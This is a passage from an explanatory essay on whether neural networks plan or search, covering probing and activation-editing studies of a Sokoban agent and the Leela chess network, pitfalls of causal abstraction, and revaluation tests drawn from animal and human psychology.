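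Retargetability doesn't require search. A player that picks an outcome at random is retargetable from death to fruit because fruit is always the more likely result. In reinforcement learning, retargetability is a property of the training process, not the finished network. DQN, an early deep-learning method, couldn't train a player to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no rearrangement of the rewards would have got its player out. A better method might train a different player for each reward, but an engineer might still be unable to redirect any of those players after training.

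### Planning for one fixed goal

Retargetability isn't necessary for search or planning. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a decision-maker that isn't retargetable because it always picks death. Such a player could still be a planner if it worked out an elaborate route to the ghost. An engineer could also burn the knockout program into a chip so that nobody could change the "greater than" sign. The chip would make the same seven comparisons, so if the program searched, the chip does too.

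Every Sokoban level has its own targets, so the DRC accepts new target positions, but the kind of goal never changes. Researchers can change which way it pushes a box by editing its activations, but this doesn't give it a goal other than solving the level. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent* describes the network as a long-range planner, but describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban.

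Good planning in a chess program can depend closely on the program's goal. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* imagines telling Stockfish, a leading chess program, to maximize its pawns instead of winning. Its tree search could run as before, but its rules for judging whether a move is likely to win would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless until someone recomputed it. The commenter expects such specialized heuristics to make programs so much faster that general ones can't compete. A respondent agrees that this holds for narrow systems, but argues that most of the danger will come from general ones.

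Task-specific planning means choosing actions by their predicted consequences for one kind of goal, and it may use heuristics that are useless for any other. General search accepts a wide range of goals and remains competent when they change. The DRC could plan for its own task without being capable of general search. An engineer could quickly write a new scoring rule into Leela's external search, but the program would probably play badly by that rule until she retrained the network that suggests its moves. How much its performance dropped before retraining would indicate how much of its skill was specific to winning at chess.

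## Planning as parts that can be found inside the network

Researchers can't use extra thinking time to test for planning in Leela's policy network or a ResNet, and when it improves the DRC's performance, the improvement has several possible explanations. A mechanistic criterion avoids both problems because it depends on whether the computation behind a move contains the parts that planning needs. Researchers who find those parts may also be able to predict where the network will fail, which they can rarely do from a record of its past moves.

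Bush and colleagues set three conditions of this kind. An agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act under their influence. The conditions don't require an explicit world model, so a model-free agent can meet them.

The drawback is that researchers need some idea of what the parts look like before they can search for them, so a network that plans in an unfamiliar way may fail the test.

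### Six signatures of search

A network that searches could leave six kinds of trace.

| Signature | What would count | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Represented options | The activations hold more than one course of action, including some that the network goes on to reject | Even where two courses are equally good, the activations only ever hold one |
| Predicted consequences | The activations encode what an action would lead to, and change when a change to the board alters the result | The activations stay the same when a new wall or piece makes the action lead elsewhere |
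| Values | Each option has a score that follows the quality of its result, and raising the score makes the network more likely to choose it | The score follows some surface feature and is wrong wherever that feature misleads |
| Comparison or pruning | Weakening one option strengthens its rival, or a dead end weakens the steps that led to it | Options gain and lose strength independently |
| Revision over steps or layers | Early steps or layers hold a faulty plan, and later ones correct it | The plan never changes once it appears, or changes without improving |
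| Control of the output | After an edit to the plan, the network acts on the edited plan | The network acts as before, or just plays worse |

No single signature is enough to establish planning, because even the half-total rule in the maze would show options, comparison and control of the output without predicting consequences.

The definitions also differ in which signatures they require. Planning requires predictions that control the output. The 2019 definition of search also requires several options and an objective that scores them. Neither requires revision, since a network could work out its plan once and never change it.

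*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that a chess network can find a winning line and then play something else, so a failure of control doesn't prove that the network didn't search.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations for every square in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in such a network would consist of facts about single squares, and they tested for two such facts. Agent approach direction is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, which direction it will come from the next time. Box push direction is whether the agent will push a box off the square later in the level and, if so, which direction it will push the next box. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

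A probe for one square has 160 weights (32 activations times five possible answers) and reads nothing from the neighbouring squares, so it can't work out a route itself. These activation probes did far better than probes that read the raw board. Expanding the input to a patch of 3 × 3 squares helped the raw-board probes a good deal but the activation probes very little, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

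When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. The paths seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels. Over the 15 recurrent steps this allowed, the decoded plan came to match what the agent later did more closely. A closer match doesn't mean a better solution, so the result is good evidence that the agent revises its plan but weaker evidence that it improves it.

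The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is qualitative. In one example, the decoded plan first takes a box along a short route that is blocked, then switches to a longer one. In another, the plan changes which box goes to which target. Evaluation would produce changes like these, but the plan might also change because a path spreading from another direction arrived late and overwrote it. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to find what makes the network drop the first route.

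Bush and colleagues have firmer evidence that the plan influences action. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long way round to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. To change this, the researchers edited the activations *g* at chosen squares by

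*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

where *w* is the set of weights that the probe uses to score a particular answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

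| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In most of these tests, random vectors also produced the long route about 30 per cent of the time, though the rate varied widely between vectors. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the short route. Random vectors still produced the long route much less often than the vectors being tested, except for box routes in the first layer. An edit that blocks one route and starts another shows only that the agent follows its plan, not how it would have chosen between the two routes.

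Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, turned these findings into a checklist of 11 claims: four about probing, four about how plans form and three about interventions. They gave a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the findings, to teams of AI agents working in a research environment called Station. The teams recovered 75.8 per cent of the claims on average, but not the claim that the network plans from both ends. The 2025 paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, so this is not independent confirmation. The checklist includes evaluating and revising a plan whose route is "infeasible or inferior", but has no item about the network assigning a value to each plan.

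### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan to the DRC's weights. The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each a grid with one activation per square, and found 59 that hold the plan, which they call path channels. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right when it is on that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others the moves from 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store plans to push boxes from the same square in different directions at different times.

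To check the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5 per cent. Part of this difference arises because there are more than 37 path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

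The network builds its plan in small pieces. Weights that respond to boxes and targets first activate a few squares beside each box and target. Other small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, then copy the activation to the next square. In a "box right" channel, activation spreads rightward from a box and leftward from a target until the two halves of the path meet. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so a path can turn, but it usually turns only when it can't continue straight ahead.

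Walls contribute negative values, and the same kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps. An alternative path can then take over. If two paths compete for the same box, their short-term channels suppress each other until only the stronger path is left.

Bush and colleagues had only examples of this pruning and comparison. In a level with two equally good paths, the researchers cut the connections between the competing channels, and both paths stayed active. They also searched 512 levels for cases in which a step of the plan had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones.

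The researchers compare the extension kernels to parts of a transition model, because each kernel moves activation to the square where a push would take the box, and negative values stop the activation at walls. They compare the activations to a value function. Targets supply positive values and obstacles supply negative ones, both spread along the paths, and the network selects the strongest path. The knockout program also passes values back from the exits, but it stores a branch's value separately from the record of which way to turn, whereas the DRC uses one activation for both the plan and its value.

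The activations only partly resemble a value function. Each move in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a true value function would give longer paths lower values, but the activations don't reflect this. The network usually chooses shorter paths because they connect first. The researchers confirmed this by starting the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

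They conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ from its training reward. The DRC does more than apply a fixed reaction to each position, because it extends several paths and drops some when they hit obstacles. But it can settle on the first path to connect before it has completed any other. Anyone who thinks that search requires comparing finished plans could reasonably say that the DRC does not search.

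The mechanism also helps explain why the DRC fails on large boards. On a 40 × 40 board, the activation fades as the path grows, and the plan can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. In a simplified calculation, if each extension passed on 85 per cent of the activation, only about 9 per cent would be left after 15 squares (0.85¹⁵ ≈ 0.09). Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise that share from 85 to 102 per cent, and the activation would no longer fade.

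The researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2. The altered network solved the course of up-and-down lanes at sizes up to 25 × 25, while the original had failed at 16 × 16 and above. It used the same replacement readout as before, so the readout alone can't explain the original failures. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop and other activations changed chaotically.

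The account is incomplete. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another. They found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, but all of them were DRCs, and another type of network might have learned something else.

### A future move in chess

Leela's policy network has activations for each of the 64 squares and uses attention to pass information between them. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store a future move in the activations for the squares that move involves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the same player's next move after the opponent's reply.

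Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching, replacing Leela's activations on one square at a time with those from an altered position. The altered position differed from the original in a small detail that mattered to Leela but hardly affected a weaker network. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. Patching the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that remained after excluding this one, the square of the first move and the square they had altered. That effect averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

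They also found an attention head, one of the parallel sets of attention links within a layer, that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the entry for that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting all of the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

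Jenner and colleagues also tested whether Leela uses the consequences of the third move. In 78 of Leela's 360 heads, attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. They blocked information leaving the third move's square in the heads that matched the piece making that move. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is evidence that Leela uses what the piece could do from its future square, and not just the square's importance.

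Finally, a probe given the landing square of the first move predicted the landing square of the third with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on a copy of the network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues found strong effects, but they chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

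### One line or several

A network that represents one good line of moves is looking ahead, and it is planning if the later moves help determine the first. This isn't search in the narrow sense, because a network could recognize the pattern of a winning combination and work out its continuation without considering alternatives. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

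*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* examines 609 positions with two good lines, where Leela gives each line's first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of one line's first move strongly favoured the other line. Patching the square of its third move often did too. The second result is more informative because it suggests that Leela represents how both lines continue and that both continuations affect its choice.

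This goes beyond a single line, but the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the others, even if the network never compares the lines before its final output. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found seems to carry information back along each line separately, whereas the competing channels in the DRC suppress each other inside the network. The experiment used chess positions where Leela was undecided, so it doesn't show whether Leela considers lines that it clearly rejects.

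The same study found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could predict the seventh only poorly. The attention head responded to a particular arrangement of landing squares, whether that arrangement arose in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests a reusable procedure, but one that depends heavily on the type of position. Diogo Cruz, who wrote the study, says he can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

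### Information that the network never uses

Probes can read information that a network doesn't use, and this may be true of the opponent's reply in chess. Probes can partly read this reply from Leela's activations, but patching the square of a separate reply has little direct effect on the first move.

Interventions answer the objection best when they produce a particular new action and not just worse play, as when Bush and colleagues sent the agent along the long route. The weights can also help distinguish the plan from features that are only correlated with it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, editing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for editing along a probe. The researchers explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. The 53.2 per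 cent figure understates the role of the agent-movement channels, because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse. In either case, the patching test could show no effect even if Leela had taken the reply into account.

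### Maps that fit any algorithm

Another objection applies even to successful interventions. Researchers have a formal account, called causal abstraction, of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. They use an alignment map to match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations. They then take two inputs, copy the value of a variable from the second run into the first, and do the same with the matching activations. The network implements the algorithm if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs:

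output of edited network = output of edited algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. On a task that involves working out which person in a sentence receives something, they also found maps with 100 per cent agreement for language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

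This could happen in the maze if a network has learned the table of best routes and its middle layer still holds all eight prizes. A complicated enough map could compute the largest prize on the left from these eight and present it as a variable in the network. If a researcher changed that variable from 9 to 1, the map would write back a set of prizes whose largest on the left is 1, and the table would give the right route for those prizes. The network would then seem to contain the knockout program's comparison, even though the map computed it.

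One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but can't carry out the algorithm themselves. The general proof then no longer applies. But some networks store information in nonlinear ways, and a linear map would miss that information. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be allowed to be.

A more flexible remedy is to count the map's complexity against the explanation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the maps needed for these universal matches look gerrymandered and must be quite complex. The experiments support this remedy to some extent, because simpler maps were enough for perfect agreement as the language models trained. Researchers can also run the same procedure on an untrained network. If the match is just as good there, it isn't evidence about what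 training produced.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two. Swapping in activations from a sentence about a woman then changes "is" to "are". The intervention works perfectly, yet the model never uses gender to choose the verb. They found such "parasite features" in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that success under intervention is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a feature.

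This problem affects the evidence from chess less than the evidence from Sokoban. In chess, Jenner and colleagues set an existing attention entry to zero, so there was no fitted map that could create a false connection. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to read the plan, not to change what the agent does, which makes a false connection less likely. But future pushes are correlated with the next action, so a probe's direction could include some of the activation that drives the next action directly. The agent's behavior after the edits is evidence against this, because it completed a whole detour and, in the examples they show, its decoded plan changed to match.

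The path channels are harder to dismiss because the researchers traced the weights that connect them. They had some freedom, since they labelled the channels by hand and shifted each one by up to two squares in either direction to line it up with the board. But bad labels could hardly explain why strengthening the extension weights made the plans reach further and let the network solve levels it had failed.

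## Can behaviour alone tell planning from habit?

Psychologists asked this about rats long before anyone asked it about neural networks. A rat that runs straight to its food may know where each corridor leads, or it may only have learned to turn left at a certain corner. Early experimenters couldn't look for a plan in the rat's brain, so they looked for situations where the two kinds of rat would behave differently.

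Daw explains the difference with a rat that presses a lever for cheese. In a habit, the sight of the lever directly triggers the press. Under Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, from 1911, this link grows stronger whenever a reward follows the press. A goal-directed press depends on knowing that pressing produces cheese and that cheese is worth having. A goal-directed rat therefore stops pressing once it has eaten its fill, while a rat acting from habit continues. Daw reports that rats with a lot of practice at the lever keep pressing even when full.

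In the classic tests, the experimenter changes what an action leads to, or what the result is worth, without letting the subject practise the action afterwards. The experimenter then offers the choice again and watches whether behaviour changes at once. Practice would spoil the test, because a habit learner would soon adjust too.

The small maze can show this if the player has no map and must learn one fixed layout by walking. Two levels of forks are enough. Turning left at the start leads to a fork with exits 1 and 2, and turning right leads to a fork with exits 3 and 4. Exits 1 to 4 hold prizes of 4, 0, 3 and 0, so the player learns to turn left twice. The experimenter then carries the player to the right-hand fork and lets it discover that exit 3 now holds 9. Back at the start, a planner turns right, but a model-free learner turns left because its stored values there are still 4 for left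 and 3 for right.

### Levers, empty mazes and blocked paths

Outcome devaluation is the most carefully controlled version. As Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe it in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a rat learns to press two levers for food pellets of two flavours. The experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness in another cage. In the test, neither lever gives food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. A goal-directed rat prefers the lever for the unspoiled flavour. Having two levers matters because sickness or discouragement might make a rat press less overall, but wouldn't make it favour one lever.

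Rats usually pass early in training, but under some conditions they fail after long practice. So the result applies to one behaviour at one stage of learning, and doesn't show whether the rat plans or acts from habit in general.

Latent learning tests begin without any reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) summarizes maze experiments by Blodgett and Tolman in which rats explored a maze with no food in it and kept making about as many errors. When food appeared at the end of the maze 3 to 11 days later, these rats did better than rats that had received food from the start but hadn't explored. The rats that explored had learned the layout without a reward to strengthen any particular turn.

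Calmness probably doesn't fully explain why rats that had explored the maze learned faster, since in an experiment by Karn and Munn they learned more effectively than rats that had only got used to confinement. Rats also learned faster when their earlier visits had ended at the future food site than when the experimenters had removed them from arbitrary places. Latent learning is therefore good evidence that rats store knowledge about the maze, but it doesn't show that they search through routes before they move, because they could use that knowledge to learn a new habit more quickly.

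In a detour test, the experimenter blocks the best path. Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, describe the original test by Tolman and Honzik, in which rats learned three paths of different lengths to food and then found the shortest one blocked. A learner with stored values can sometimes pass this test, because its second-highest value may already belong to the second-best path. It has more trouble when the barrier is on a stretch that the two best paths share, because the second path still ranks next in its stored values, although a map would show that only the third is open.

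Fakhari and colleagues tested people on a grid of 4 × 7 squares with hidden walls and penalties. In their first experiment, the best route was blocked in about a third of the test trials. From the point where people had to choose again, the shorter remaining route was worth 38.8 points on average and the longer one 48, so taking the next shortest route was the wrong choice. The researchers fitted 12 models to people's choices on open routes, then used the same settings to predict their detours. A model-based learner predicted them best. Predicting the detours this way is a stricter test than fitting them directly, but people met 13 blocked trials with the same start and goal and could have learned the better detour from the first few. A later experiment varied the start and goal.

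### Storing where a choice leads

For many years, researchers treated success after any change far from the point of choice as a sign of model-based learning. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes two such changes. In reward revaluation, the rewards at the ends of two familiar sequences are swapped. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay where they are but the paths to them are swapped. The subject learns of the change by starting from the middle of each sequence, then chooses between the two beginnings.

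A learner can pass the first test and fail the second if it stores a successor representation. This is a record, for each situation, of how often the learner expects to visit every other situation afterwards, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula, which in its simplest form is

V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s*′) · R(*s*′).

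M(*s*, *s*′) is the expected discounted number of visits to *s*′ after starting in *s*, and R(*s*′) is the reward there. Because the learner stores M and R separately, it can use a new reward immediately by multiplying M(*s*, *s*′) by R(*s*′) and summing over *s*′, without tracing any route. But M describes the routes the learner used to take, and the learner can correct M only by travelling them again.

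In the maze with four exits, a left turn at the start has always led the player to exit 1 and a right turn to exit 3, because it learned to turn left at both later forks. The table shows the player's first turn after each of four changes that make right the better choice at the start. The player discovers each change by starting from the later forks. Rewards are not discounted for delay.

| Change | Planner | Successor representation | Model-free learner |
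|---|---|---|---|
| The prize at exit 3 rises from 3 to 9 | Right | Right (9 against 4) | Left |
| A prize of 2 appears at the right-hand fork itself | Right | Right (2 + 3 against 4) | Left |
| The two pairs of exits change places | Right | Left (3 against 4) | Left |
| The prize at exit 4 rises from 0 to 9 | Right | Left (3 against 4) | Left |

The last row is called policy revaluation. The player knows that exit 4 now holds 9, but its record shows no visits to exit 4 after a right turn at the start, so exit 4 adds nothing to the value it assigns to turning right. A planner would notice that it could turn the other way at the second fork to reach that exit.

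Juliani, Barnett and colleagues (2022) ran simulations of this kind in *Neuro-Nav*, a library of standard learning programs and mazes. The successor-representation and model-based programs both adapted when the goal moved, but only the model-based program adapted when the layout changed. Latent learning is also weaker evidence of planning, because a successor representation can produce it. Menezes and colleagues built a neural network that learns a successor representation and let it explore for 50 unrewarded trials. After they introduced a reward, it learned to reach the goal faster than a copy that had not explored. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped most, as it had with rats.

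People seem to combine methods. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. Neither a pure planner nor a pure model-free learner should show this difference, but a learner that uses a successor representation should. A successor representation can't be people's only method, though, because they also adjusted to changed transitions to some extent.

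Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, gave 520 people a larger test with ten situations and four routes. They concluded that the choices didn't fit standard planning, model-free learning or a mixture of the two. People probably used something close to a successor representation based on random moves, which records where a person would end up by choosing at random at every fork. But a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions could also explain the choices. In their simulations, an ordinary successor-representation learner produced its supposed signature only when it discounted later rewards heavily, and it often didn't learn the best route in the first place.

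In the original maze with eight exits, a learner with a random-move record always turns the same way as the half-total rule. It values each side of a fork at the average of the prizes behind it, and because both sides have the same number of exits, the side with the higher average also has the higher total. This learner would also pass the test in the last row of the table, because random turns reach exit 4 half the time, making the right side worth (3 + 9)/2 = 6, against 2 for the left. A heuristic can therefore react sensibly to a distant change, provided it reads its features from up-to-date knowledge.

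In the study by Musial and colleagues, drinkers also seemed to rely more on model-free learning, which uses stored predictions, when the task took place in a virtual bar than when it took place in an apartment. This applied both to the half with high-risk drinking habits and to the other half. The researchers had expected the high-risk group to rely more on stored predictions than the other group, but it didn't.

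### The two-step task

Devaluation surprises a rat only the first few times. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) uses a task designed to include a small revaluation on every trial. A person chooses A or B. Choice A leads to state X 70 per cent of the time and to state Y 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. In each state, the person chooses again between two options, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so there is always something new to learn.

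To see how the strategies separate, treat each state as having a single option and start every value at 0.5. After each trial, the learner moves the relevant value one fifth of the way toward the result, which is 1 for a payment and 0 for none. If A leads to Y and pays, a habit learner raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.6 and repeats it. A planner raises the value of Y to 0.6 and works out

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53,  B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

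It switches to B because B is the better way to get back to Y. The four possible trials after choosing A give the following values.

| Result of choosing A | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| X, paid | A 0.60, B 0.50: repeats A | A 0.57, B 0.53: repeats A |
| X, not paid | A 0.40, B 0.50: switches | A 0.43, B 0.47: switches |
| Y, paid | A 0.60, B 0.50: repeats A | A 0.53, B 0.57: switches |
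| Y, not paid | A 0.40, B 0.50: switches | A 0.47, B 0.43: repeats A |

Only the rare trials, in the last two rows, distinguish the learners. Seventeen people each went through 201 trials, and as a group they showed both patterns. Payment made them more likely to repeat a choice, as in a habit, but the effect of payment also depended on whether the transition was common or rare. Daw and colleagues then fitted a mixture,

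value = *w* × planner's value + (1 − *w*) × habit value,

and the median *w* was 0.39. With the invented values above, such a person would still favour A after it led to Y and paid, but by only 0.045, compared with 0.077 after it led to X and paid. The planning shows up as a weaker preference and not necessarily as a switch.

Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, which earlier work had linked to model-free learning, reflected both kinds of value in proportions that matched the person's choices. The researchers took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free system.

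The task can't distinguish planning from every alternative, though. Musial and colleagues point out that a successor representation passes, because the task changes the rewards but not the transitions. The planner's sum above is the same as the successor formula, which multiplies the stored chances of reaching X and Y by their current values and adds the results.

### Sophisticated habits

Akam and colleagues raise a more damaging objection. They simulated several learners on the two-step task and on a simpler version. In the simpler version, the common transition happens 80 per cent of the time and each state has one option. One state gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these rates swap from time to time.

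They simplified the task because planning barely helps in the original version. With the best settings, their planner earned a reward on 55.7 per cent of trials and their habit learner on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds by simulation that planning earns no extra reward in that version. Human volunteers who have heard the rules may plan anyway, but an animal has little reason to. In the simpler version, the planner earned a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 per cent.

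But now the ordinary habit learner appeared to plan. It repeated choices more often after rewarded common trials and unrewarded rare ones, although it did not use transitions. This happened because of the preferences it had learned before each trial. When it strongly favoured one choice, that choice was usually the right one, and right choices make some kinds of trial more likely. For example, an unrewarded rare trial follows a right choice with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. These trials therefore tended to occur when the learner already strongly favoured its choice and would have repeated it anyway. Akam and colleagues removed the false signal by adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice had been right.

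No such correction rules out their next example, which they call reward-as-cue. This learner treats the result of the last trial as a signal for what to do next. With enough experience, it learns to choose A after a reward at X or no reward at Y, and B after a reward at Y or no reward at X. These rules give exactly the planner's choices in the table above. They stay the same when the reward rates change, and the learner never considers where A or B will lead. Animals easily learn that a light or a tone signals which action to take, so a well-practised animal might learn to use the place of its last reward in the same way.

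This learner has a short memory, which gives it away. Its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's values carry traces of many earlier ones. Akam and colleagues therefore simulated another learner, latent-state, which assumes that either X or Y is the good state and updates its belief after every trial. Suppose it starts undecided and receives a payment at Y. The probability that X is the good state falls to

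(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2,

and after another payment at Y it falls to about 0.06. (The full version also allows for a small chance that the states have just exchanged roles.) When the learner believes in X it chooses A, and when it believes in Y it chooses B, by a fixed rule.

The latent-state learner earned about as much reward as the planner, and its choices depended on past trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting each model to the simulated choices, because each learner's own model fitted its choices best. This method works when the model that produced the choices is among the candidates. A rat's actual strategy may not be among them, so the best-fitting model may only be the closest one tested.

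Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, cite work suggesting that behaviour that looks model-free may come from planning with wrong beliefs about the task. They add that people may simulate outcomes when a reward arrives or while resting between trials, as well as when they choose. An apparent habit may therefore store the results of earlier planning, as the maze table could.

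One way to make the four-entry table fail is to change the transitions as well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which A sometimes starts leading mostly to Y and B mostly to X. After that change, a reward at Y should be followed by choosing A, so the old entries are wrong. A planner that keeps track of the transitions can still choose correctly.

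A larger table could handle the reversals, however. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version of the task in which a cue announces each reversal, so eight entries are enough, four for each setting of the cue. Without a cue, a latent-state learner could track four hidden conditions, defined by which state is good and which way the transitions run, and store one choice for each. The reversals rule out the simple habits, but a learner could store a response to any change that recurs often enough.

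### Giving the tests to networks

A rat keeps learning throughout an experiment, but researchers usually fix a network's weights when training ends. After that, a change in what an action leads to can affect the network's choices only through its input or its memory. Suppose an experimenter secretly changed the rules of Sokoban so that boxes could no longer move left. A ResNet would keep trying to push them left whether or not it plans, because it has no memory of failed pushes. If the experimenter made the change visible by adding a wall, the network would have a different board as input. Neither version is a proper revaluation test, and the same is true for Leela's policy network. A suitable subject needs a memory and has to discover information as it acts.

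The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) meet both conditions. They act in ForageWorld, a modified version of the game Craftax, where they must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The arena measures 96 × 96 squares, but the agent sees only 9 × 11 of them at a time. A food source is temporarily empty after the agent eats from it, so the agent has to leave and return later. The researchers trained recurrent networks with a model-free method and tested them in new arenas with their weights fixed.

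The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then took direct routes back to food patches they had found. Networks without recurrence did much worse. The researchers also used each agent's position 50 steps before a meal to study which patch it chose. Agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators, while nearby water made no difference.

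Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this "planning-like" and stress that the agents have no explicit world model. The agent can't see the patch when it sets off, so the behaviour does show sensible use of memory. But an agent following a rule such as "head for the remembered patch with the most food and the fewest predators" would behave the same way without comparing the consequences of different routes. The researchers trained some of the agents to report their own position as well as to survive, and without that training the agents did worse in large arenas.

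A detour could help distinguish planning from habit. An experimenter might let the agent approach from the far side and discover that a new wall blocks its usual route from home to a patch. If the agent later left home by another route, without first going to the wall, it would be combining two separate experiences. Turning aside only after bumping into the wall would be much weaker evidence of planning.

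*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general test environment, a three-dimensional arena with simulated physics in which an experimenter can place walls, ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and rewards. Its main collection has 900 tasks based on animal research, covering spatial reasoning, working memory, number and tool use. Other tasks test whether an agent keeps track of objects out of sight. In one, the agent can't move while a reward drops behind a wall, and then has to find it. Animals, children and networks can all take comparable tests, which is useful, but a total score over the 900 tasks would be weak evidence about whether an agent plans. An agent can find the hidden reward, for example, by remembering where it disappeared. Researchers therefore need to work out, for each task, how an agent might succeed without planning.

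The organizers of a 2020 competition kept the 900 tasks secret so that entrants couldn't train on them. The tasks are now public, and programs can generate thousands of variations of them.

### Subjects that have practised the test

A revaluation test is persuasive because the network has never been rewarded for the right response before. But it may have encountered the same kind of change millions of times in training, so even in a new maze, it may already have learned how to respond to a changed reward.

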